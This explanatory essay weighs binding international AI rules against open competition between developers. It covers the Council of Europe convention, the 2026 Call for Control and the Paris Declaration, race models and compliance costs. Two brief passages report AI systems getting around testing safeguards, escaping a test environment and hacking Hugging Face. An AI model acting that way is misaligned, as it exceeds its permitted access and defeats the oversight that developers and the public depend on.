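# Binding International Rules for AI and Open Competition Between Developers

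## What binding rules and open competition mean, and where AI stands

Binding international rules for artificial intelligence are obligations that states accept under international law, usually by ratifying a treaty, and then impose on companies through their own laws. Almost none exist yet. Most of what governments have agreed about AI is soft law, meaning declarations, standards and commitments that guide conduct but create no legal obligation. Some states, researchers and AI companies want binding rules for the most capable models, and Singapore has proposed a convention. The US government opposes global rules, and other critics expect such rules to protect the largest developers, slow innovation or legalize a cartel.

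The dispute is about whether binding rules and open competition can coexist, and both terms are imprecise. A treaty can be legally binding and still require almost nothing. Two people who defend "competition" may mean different things, such as a start-up's chance to enter the market and a country's lead over a rival.

### From a treaty to a company

A treaty binds the states that join it, and its duties reach a company only through one of those states. If governments agreed to a treaty requiring developers to test powerful models before release, a developer would have to test its models only after a state had joined the treaty and applied the requirement to that developer.

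When a treaty requires ratification, a state signs it first. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing shows willingness to continue the process but does not establish consent to be bound. In the meantime, the signatory's one duty is to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. To ratify, a government usually needs its parliament's approval (in the United States, two thirds of the Senate), and it then deposits a formal document with the body that keeps the treaty. The treaty may still not bind the state immediately, because a treaty normally enters into force only once a fixed number of states have ratified it.

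The state must then implement the duty in its own law. Its legislature or a regulator decides which companies the testing rule covers, what counts as a test, who reads the results and how large the fine is. Courts in some countries apply ratified treaties directly, but a clause addressed to governments seldom specifies what a company must do. A developer that skips the test therefore breaks national law, and the national regulator takes action against it. If the state never passes the law, it breaches the treaty, and it is up to the other parties to respond with whatever means the treaty gives them. A state that has not joined the treaty, called a non-party, has no obligations under it.

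Ratifying a treaty does not by itself give competing developers the same safety duties, although supporters of treaties often promise such a level playing field. If the treaty leaves the details to national law, a developer in one member state may face months of outside testing while its rival in another only has to submit a form.

Binding rules also differ in how much they require. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* compares two binding climate treaties. The Kyoto Protocol required states to meet emissions targets they had negotiated together, which probably kept out some large polluters, including the United States. The Paris Agreement, which more than 190 parties have joined, requires each state to submit its own goal but does not legally require the state to achieve it.

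Kyoto also shows how a framework convention works. Such a treaty sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty that needs its own ratification, so a state can join the framework but not the protocol. The United States, for example, ratified the 1992 climate convention but never ratified Kyoto. The attraction for AI is that a framework can be agreed sooner. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, recounts the choice European drafters faced. Their 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons for a framework: detailed duties might be premature, states would be readier to sign up, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The drawback is that a framework without protocols may require very little of developers.

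Soft law skips all of these steps. Governments can agree a declaration in weeks, and companies can sign it too. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2026), a study from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority of them non-binding. The United Nations' work on AI has also been mostly non-binding. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on ethics, a scientific panel, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that first met in Geneva in July 2026. The paper describes some UN talks as heading towards a legally binding instrument, but those talks are about autonomous weapons.

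Soft law can become binding if a regulator copies a voluntary standard into law or a government writes it into its purchasing contracts. The standard then binds anyone covered by that law or contract. Until then, a signatory that abandons the standard risks embarrassment but not a lawsuit.

### Rival firms, new firms and rival states

"Competition" covers at least three things in this debate.

One kind of competition is rivalry between existing firms over price, quality and speed of release. Another is entry, the ability of a new company to start up and win customers. An entry barrier is a cost or legal condition that a newcomer must meet before it can compete with established firms. The third kind is rivalry between states, which want the economic and military advantages of leading in AI. The Harvard International Review notes a common American worry that more AI regulation would give Chinese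 firms a "leg up". That worry is about national position, and it would remain however many firms competed in the American market.

Different kinds of competition can move in opposite directions. A strict licensing scheme might leave three licensed companies undercutting each other every month while no new company ever enters the market. A government that merges its best laboratories into a national champion might gain on a foreign rival but end competition at home.

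Only a few companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest current capability. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. Sebastian Raschka reported in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight group on one independent index.

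Open weights matter especially for market entry, because a firm that could never pay for frontier training can build a product on a downloaded model. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule that applied only to American developers would cover the leading developers but not the closest free substitutes for their models. Restricting open weights everywhere would instead take away a cheap way into the market.

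### Duties of process, prohibitions and limits

Rules, like competition, come in several kinds. Duties of process require a developer to test its model, document the risks, report serious incidents, and give outside evaluators access. A developer that does all this may still build and sell whatever it likes, unless the rule also lets a regulator refuse approval. Prohibitions ban particular uses or products. Limits on capability or pace restrict how capable a model may be or how quickly capabilities may grow. These limits include pacing, which is the deliberate slowing of frontier capability so that safety work can keep up.

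A capability threshold is a measured level of model ability at which extra duties or limits begin. The same measurement may trigger either a procedural duty or a limit, which causes a good deal of confusion. Requiring developers to hire an outside evaluator above the threshold adds expense and delay, whereas requiring them to stop there ends competition at that point.

| Kind of rule | Rivalry between existing firms | Entry of new firms | Rivalry between states |
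|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of process | Little effect if all bear the same duties | Fixed costs weigh most on small firms | Developers in non-party states may save the cost |
| Prohibitions | Removes one product or method from the contest | Matters only to firms that planned to sell it | Non-party states can still offer it |
| Limits on capability or pace | Restricts the main thing frontier developers compete on | May help followers catch up, or freeze the leaders' position | A state that complies alone may lose its lead |

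The table shows the direction of each effect but not its size. Testing is the clearest example of a rule that can burden small companies more. A $5 million evaluation would take 0.05% of annual revenue at a company with $10 billion and 50% at a company with $10 million. These figures are illustrative, and evidence is needed to establish actual compliance costs. The entry for limits and new firms points both ways because the effect depends on how the limit is designed. A ceiling that applies to every company gives those behind time to reach it, while a freeze that keeps existing models on sale but blocks new ones of the same strength protects the companies that already sell them.

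### The Council of Europe convention

One treaty on AI in general, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is meant to be binding. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The EU and eleven non-European observers, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations, but China did not.

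The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" measures so that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must cover transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Parties must ensure that harms are identified, documented and mitigated throughout a system's life, with testing before first use "where appropriate". They must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Nearly all of these duties are procedural. The treaty itself prohibits no uses and sets no limit on AI capability or the pace of development.

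The convention binds private companies only loosely. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For everyone else, including frontier developers that sell to the public, a party must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. It may apply the treaty's principles to companies, or take "other appropriate measures" and declare that choice. The explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) adds that a party can meet this obligation without new legislation and that voluntary measures can count. It also states that the convention "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI.

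The treaty was originally stricter. Stoyanova traced the public drafts and found that the June 2022 version covered AI activities by both public and private actors. The drafters dropped that direct regulation in the July 2023 draft. Critics have blamed the United States for diluting the text, but Stoyanova cautions that any single state's influence is hard to document because the negotiators kept their positions confidential.

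Three exclusions narrow the treaty further. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion may matter most for frontier AI, because a model being trained or tested in a laboratory would often fall outside the treaty.

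Enforcement is mild. Each party sets up its own independent oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party may leave on about three months' notice. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* pointed out that the treaty contains no specific sanctions for governments that fail to comply.

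GPPi's study concludes that the exemptions for private companies and national security will probably weaken the convention, but that the compromises also made it easier to join and adapt. Stoyanova argues that the convention's abstract wording does not necessarily make its obligations weak, because courts and governments can read its principles together with existing human rights law. That is plausible for, say, a welfare agency that uses an algorithm to decide claims, but it applies less to frontier developers, because the convention leaves most of what they do either to each government's discretion or outside its scope.

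The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count toward those three. It would then take effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified. China could join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

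A Council of Europe leaflet includes all G7 members among the signatories. The Dutch record names Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not France, Germany or Italy, so the leaflet is correct only if the EU's signature counts for those three.

The declarations in that record show that the treaty would apply unevenly to companies once in force. Norway will apply the full set of principles to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the principles through its existing AI Act, which binds companies directly, so EU ratification seems to add little or nothing to what a developer selling in Europe must already do.

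### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Two texts from the autumn of 2026 deal with frontier models specifically, and both are soft law.

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

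The Call does not demand binding oversight or use the word "binding", although some press reports described it as such a demand. The leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, but the companies would write these protocols themselves, and the text names no law that would make the testing compulsory. The leaders also ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states only to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. This body could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The Call leaves open what the states would decide at such a meeting and whether it would bind anyone, so the result could be a treaty or another voluntary network.

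Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine heads of state and government and nine chief executives signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Government of the Netherlands published the text on 10 November.

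Paris is more specific than the Call about what developers should do. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use", a stage that the Council of Europe convention largely leaves out. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, conditions that a reluctant company could use to avoid it. On open weights, developers acknowledge the danger that users will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

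Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. All sides agree to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This is the closest the declaration comes to hard law, and the legal force would come from the national authority. The declaration does not provide for ratification or penalties.

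In the table's terms, the Call and the Declaration contain almost only duties of process. A shutdown mechanism gives a developer the means to stop, but neither text specifies when it must. They therefore directly affect competition mainly through the cost of testing and reporting, and through who doesn't sign. Neither the United States nor China signed either text. Of the three companies with the strongest public models, Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris and Google did not. The list of companies includes no Chinese developer.

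## The case that common rules keep competition fair

A company can decline to sign the Paris Declaration, or sign it and stop testing a year later, without breaking any law. Supporters of binding rules think this freedom puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A developer that spends three months testing a model launches three months after a rival that skipped the tests. By then it has also paid the testers and lost some customers to the rival. Its managers may decide against testing even if they want to do it. If the law required every developer to test, all of them would bear the delay and the cost, so no firm would lose its place in the market by being careful. Firms would still compete on price and quality, but they could no longer gain an advantage by skipping tests.

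Heads of leading laboratories have described their own position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has since called for pacing, agreed but said an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to get. Each company would hold back if the others had to, and the same reasoning applies to a duty to test, though a pause goes much further.

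### Singapore's proposal and other calls for rules

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of common rules at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that he asked states to consider every possibility, among them a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Balakrishnan offered no draft treaty, but he wanted common rules to include rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an international institution to set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecoms.

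Balakrishnan told the Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt to AI, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies with frontier models. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) quotes him at an Asia Society discussion opposing even "just putting the brakes on AI". He compared AI to driving, where a fast car needs good brakes and drivers who cross borders need traffic lights that everyone understands in the same way. "Rules do not stop us or slow us down", he told the Assembly, because they give people the confidence to move faster.

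Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments must now manage the risks of AI as they have managed other global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by frontier developers was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

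Of these proposals, the closest to a level playing field came from Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who together led the safety discussions at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they call for common rules under which developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also want the UN to develop a shared safety baseline from existing codes and standards, on which each country could build.

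Urgency and precedent are reasons to want some kind of international rules. Whether those rules would make competition fairer depends on what a careful firm loses without them.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two equally strong developers are each deciding whether to test their next model properly or skip the tests. The profit figures below are invented and could be in billions of dollars. If both firms test, each earns 3. If both skip, each earns 2, because accidents cost them more than they save. If only one skips, it reaches the market first and earns 6.5, while the firm that tested loses 1.5.

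| One firm's choice | Its result if the rival tests | Its result if the rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 | −1.5 |
| Skip | 6.5 | 2 |
| Skip and pay a certain penalty of 4 | 2.5 | −2 |

Without a penalty, a firm earns 3.5 more by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. Its profit rises from 3 to 6.5 if the rival tests, and from a loss of 1.5 to a profit of 2 if the rival skips. Both firms therefore skip and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm ends up 1 worse off because its own skipping gains it 3.5, but its rival's skipping costs it 4.5.

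A promise to test does not help, because each firm still gains 3.5 by breaking it. A penalty above 3.5 does help if it is certain to be imposed. With a penalty of 4, a firm whose rival tests earns 2.5 by skipping and 3 by testing. If its rival skips, it earns −2 by skipping and −1.5 by testing. Testing is now better in both cases, so neither firm pays the penalty, and each earns 1 more than it did without the rule. This is why supporters say that a binding rule can be in the interest of the companies it binds.

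The example's conclusion depends partly on its figures. If skipping gained a firm only a week's lead, or if accidents ruined the firm that caused them, the top right and bottom left of the table would change and the dilemma might disappear. Researchers have therefore tried to work out when rivalry produces this dilemma.

### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the best-known formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, a team chooses how much safety to give up, rather than giving up all or none of it.

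Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

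Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety a little improves its chance of winning, and it values that improvement more the greater its enmity. In exchange it accepts a little more danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if that fraction is 1 or more. With *µ* = 1, full enmity and two teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A team in a crowded race would seldom have won anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

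The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the report's formulas, when *µ* = 1. At that value, a team that drops every precaution gains just enough to close the largest possible gap in capability.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
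| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger, and so does more information, which surprised the researchers. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that didn't know how close its rival was would be more careful.

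As an exception, extra teams can make the race slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give a 4.7% chance of disaster with two teams and 4.0% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The model supports the first half of the level-playing-field argument, that rivals may cut safety even though a disaster would hurt them too. It gives less support to the second half, that common rules would prevent this, because it includes no regulator or law. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as one way out, but the most helpful step they propose regarding the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge, which conflicts with the goal of an open market. The model also assumes that the first team to finish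 takes the whole prize and that each team chooses its level of safety only once. Developers today release AI models every few months and customers switch between them, so falling behind is seldom final.

A little behavioural evidence also fits the worry about careless rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a simplified race based their choices on their opponent's earlier actions, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. However, the participants did not face a developer's lawyers, insurers or customers.

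### Later models

Recent work has mostly supported the 2013 report's finding that extra competitors increase the danger, but not its finding that information does.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize, share the risk of catastrophe, and divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety. Laboratories put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and Gan fitted the model to the 75%, which came from another group's worked example. The results also depend on the assumption that laboratories share out a fixed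 total hazard. If each extra laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, although total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

Newer models suggest instead that information about rivals can make a race safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Firms that can watch each other and respond have a reason to be patient. In the 2013 model, a team could not respond to a rival's later conduct, so it could use information only to judge how close the race was.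 The reporting duties in recent declarations would therefore add to the danger under the 2013 model and reduce it under the 2026 model.

Sharing the technology itself has a stronger effect than knowing a rival's position. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, though, publication comes late, companies keep some research private, and findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

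*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also challenges the prisoner's dilemma. Under the strategies that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable. When the risk is high enough, only restraint is stable, and self-interested firms hold back without any law.

The two-firm example shows how this can happen. Suppose that if one or both firms skip their tests, each firm faces an extra expected loss of 4 from a shared disaster. If its rival tests, a firm now earns 3 by testing and 2.5 by skipping. If its rival skips, the firm loses 5.5 by testing and 2 by skipping. Each firm therefore does better by making the same choice as its rival. A penalty of 4 had a different effect because only the firm that skipped paid it.

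In this second game, firms need confidence in each other more than they need punishment. Balakrishnan's traffic lights fit it well, since a driver goes through on green because she expects the others to stop. *Racing to Ruin* describes how such confidence fails. In its model, each firm would stop developing if its rival did, but learns that the rival has stopped only after a delay. If detection is slow enough, both may race forever, making disaster certain, and this is the only outcome if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster detection can even make things worse for a while, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A common rule with inspections could supply the missing confidence, even with modest fines.

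*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise disputes that racing is always best, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is rational for both the United States and China. Their subject is states, which can consider harm to their whole population, whereas the firms in these models consider only their own lost profits. Firms may therefore keep racing at a level of risk that a government would reject. *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assume that both firms know how dangerous development is. Real developers disagree about the danger, and the least worried developer has the least reason to hold back.

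### Whether customers already reward safety

A law requiring tests is unnecessary if buyers punish carelessness enough. In the example, a firm that expected to lose more than 3.5 in business by skipping its tests would run them even without the law.

In some race models, such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a careless developer may be found out, and customers then refuse its product. If exposure cut the firm's 6.5 to zero in the two-firm example, skipping tests against a careful rival would earn less than testing only when the chance of exposure exceeded about 54%. Against a careless rival, even certain exposure would not make testing the better choice, since earning nothing is better than losing 1.5, unless the careful firm picked up the customers its rival lost. The 2020 model assumes the chance of exposure, so it doesn't show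 whether real customers are this watchful.

Supporters of rules have a better reply than doubting that customers pay attention. Customers may reward the kinds of safety that protect them and ignore the kinds that protect everyone else. A company that buys a coding assistant will notice if it leaks passwords, and can switch to another. The same company loses nothing directly if the model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, one of the dangers Balakrishnan listed. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the setback from unsafe development falls on the developer itself. Where that is true, the case for a common rule is weak. It probably isn't true for large-scale misuse or loss of control, so the argument for binding rules is strongest there and much weaker for ordinary product quality.

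### Whether the required tests reduce risk

Both firms do better under the rule because their tests prevent accidents. If the law instead required a test that costs 0.5 and finds nothing, the firms would still compete on equal terms, but each would earn 1.5 instead of the 2 it earned without the test.

A useful test can also lose part of its effect if developers respond by moving faster. In Gan's model, every laboratory's safety share was raised from 5% to 25% of its computing power, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 53.6%. Safer research made speed less dangerous, so the laboratories went faster, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Adding a common limit on research reduced the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for safety controls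 and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

The model probably exaggerates the effect, because it leaves out income from customers and so lets laboratories stop serving them. Even so, a fall from 75% to 53.6% is a large benefit, and a supporter of common rules can accept the calculation and still want the tests. That supporter would find it harder to also agree with Balakrishnan that rules let everyone move faster, because in this model the extra speed offsets part of the safety gain.

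To address the problem of useless tests, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose that independent evaluators run the tests against agreed thresholds. This guards against companies judging their own results, but it doesn't guarantee that the evaluators know what to look for. A treaty that fixed today's tests in detail would be slow to change if they turned out to miss something, which is one reason to prefer a framework convention.

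### Whether enforcement reaches every rival

Uneven enforcement weakens this position the most, because it can put firms that obey the rule at a disadvantage. Suppose one developer faces the certain penalty of 4 for skipping tests, while its rival in another country faces none and skips them. The first developer does best by testing, because it then loses 1.5 instead of 2, and its rival earns 6.5. Both would have earned 2 without the rule, so the law-abiding firm is 3.5 worse off and its rival is 4.5 better off.

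Treaty membership does not solve this, as Norway's and Ukraine's different choices under the Council of Europe convention show. States with identical laws can also enforce them differently. If a regulator catches only half of the firms that skip their tests, the fine has to exceed 7 to have the same effect as a guaranteed penalty of 3.5. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 35, and a government may hesitate to impose that on its national champion.

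One reply is that governments can check compliance. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) hold that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier development and deployment. If so, regulators could make detection almost certain and keep fines moderate. Internal models are the difficult case, since a developer can gain a lead from a system it has never released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows why such a hidden lead tempts firms to stop complying.

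Another reply is to attach the duty to the market instead of the company's home country, as the EU does when it applies its AI Act to developers that sell in Europe. A foreign firm then has to test its models or give up those customers. This puts rivals on equal terms within that market. However, a developer that earns enough elsewhere can stay away, and states outside a treaty can still offer it a home. The rule can be fair without covering every company, but it must cover any rival strong enough to take customers from a firm that obeys it. At the frontier, that means developers in both the United States and China.

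## The case that binding rules favour the largest developers

The two firms in the testing example were equally strong, so a common rule cost them the same. Critics of binding rules start from the fact that real developers differ enormously in size. Complying with a safety rule can cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but the large developer spreads the expense over far more sales. The large developer also has the staff and access to help write the rule, and can steer it towards its own existing practices. If governments then put the rule in a treaty, a mistake that favours the large developer becomes hard to correct.

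A rule can harm competition by imposing unequal costs, even if nobody intended that effect. Regulatory capture is a separate problem, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit.

### A $20 million rule

Most of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. An evaluator checking whether a model can help build a weapon does much the same work for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. Suppose, for illustration, that tests, lawyers and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million, and few companies could lose that much and stay in business.

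The obvious remedy is to exempt small developers, here those with revenue below $500 million. The last column of the table shows a more gradual version, in which a developer pays 4% of its revenue above $500 million, up to the full $20 million.

| Annual revenue | Same bill for everyone | Exemption below $500 million | Gradual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| $499 million | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
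| $500 million | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| $750 million | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The exemption spares the $50 million firm but creates a jump in costs at $500 million of revenue. A developer that grows from $499 million to $500 million has to spend $20 million on compliance. If it keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit before compliance costs, its profit drops from $49.9 million to $30 million and doesn't recover until revenue reaches $699 million. Until then, it would have been better off staying below the threshold or selling itself to a large developer that already complies, and either choice would leave the largest developers with one fewer growing rival.

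The gradual contribution removes the jump. However, the whole test still has to be run, so if a developer pays only part of the bill, someone else has to pay the rest. This is one argument for public funding, with a government institute running the tests and developers paying according to size. Public money would not cover everything, since the developer would still have to wait for results and assign engineers to help the testers. If the state paid $15 million of the $20 million, the firm with $50 million in revenue would still spend a tenth of that revenue on the remainder.

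Exempting firms with low revenue also weakens safety, because a laboratory with rich investors and no customers could train a dangerous model without being bound by the rules. For now, a revenue threshold would still cover the developers behind the best-known incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Anthropic and Google have disclosed incidents too. A capability threshold would cover the laboratory without customers, but it would again impose the 40% bill on any small firm that crossed it.

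A cost of $20 million hardly matters at the frontier. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser put this year's planned infrastructure spending by the four largest American AI companies at nearly $700 billion, and $20 million is about 0.003% of that. A newcomer who can raise the money to train a frontier model can also pay for the tests. The cost argument is much stronger for companies that train smaller models or adapt existing ones, if the rules cover them.

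### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may even welcome a cost that it has to pay itself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains why. If a new cost hurts a firm's competitors more, they produce less or charge more, and the firm can raise its own price. It gains if its price rises by more than its average cost. In the older theory of predatory pricing, the large firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. Raising rivals' costs requires no such losses and can be profitable even if every rival stays in business.

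A standard example comes from coal mining. In United Mine Workers v. Pennington, a 1965 US Supreme Court case, a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large mines of conspiring to impose high wages across the industry. Large mines used more machinery and fewer miners per ton of coal, so the same wage increase raised their costs less.

Suppose the $10 billion developer sells 100 million subscriptions at $100 a year. Its $20 million bill adds 20 cents to the cost of each. The $50 million developer sells 500,000 subscriptions at the same price, so the same $20 million bill adds $40 to the cost of each. If the small firm and others like it left the market, and the leader could then charge $1 more without losing customers, it would collect an extra $100 million for $20 million in costs.

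The theory requires several conditions to hold at once, and some AI markets meet them better than others. The cost in this example is fixed, so it doesn't make serving one more customer more expensive. A small firm that stays in business therefore has little direct reason to raise its price, and the leader gains mainly if small firms close, never start, or lose months to testing. The theory also requires that competition from those small firms is what keeps the leader's price down. Among general-purpose chatbots it probably isn't, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restrain each other's prices and would all pay roughly the same amount. The theory fits better in a specialised market such as hospital software, where a few small companies might be the leader's main competition.

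Customers must also have no alternative. If they can download a free model that meets their needs, the leader loses them when it raises its price by $1 and gets nothing for the $20 million it paid. Rules that restricted open-weight models would remove that alternative.

### Duties that an open-weight developer cannot meet

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and switch it off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and the developer cannot see how people use the copies or take them back. Developers that publish weights may therefore be unable to comply with rules written for hosted models.

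| Duty | Developer that hosts its model | Developer that publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Can comply | Can comply, but should also test versions whose safeguards users have removed |
| Report serious incidents | Can search its own records | Learns of an incident only if someone reports it |
| Cut off a dangerous user | Closes the account | Cannot |
| Keep safeguards in place | Can update them at any time | Cannot stop users from removing them |
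| Withdraw an unsafe model | Switches it off | Can stop distributing it, but existing copies remain |

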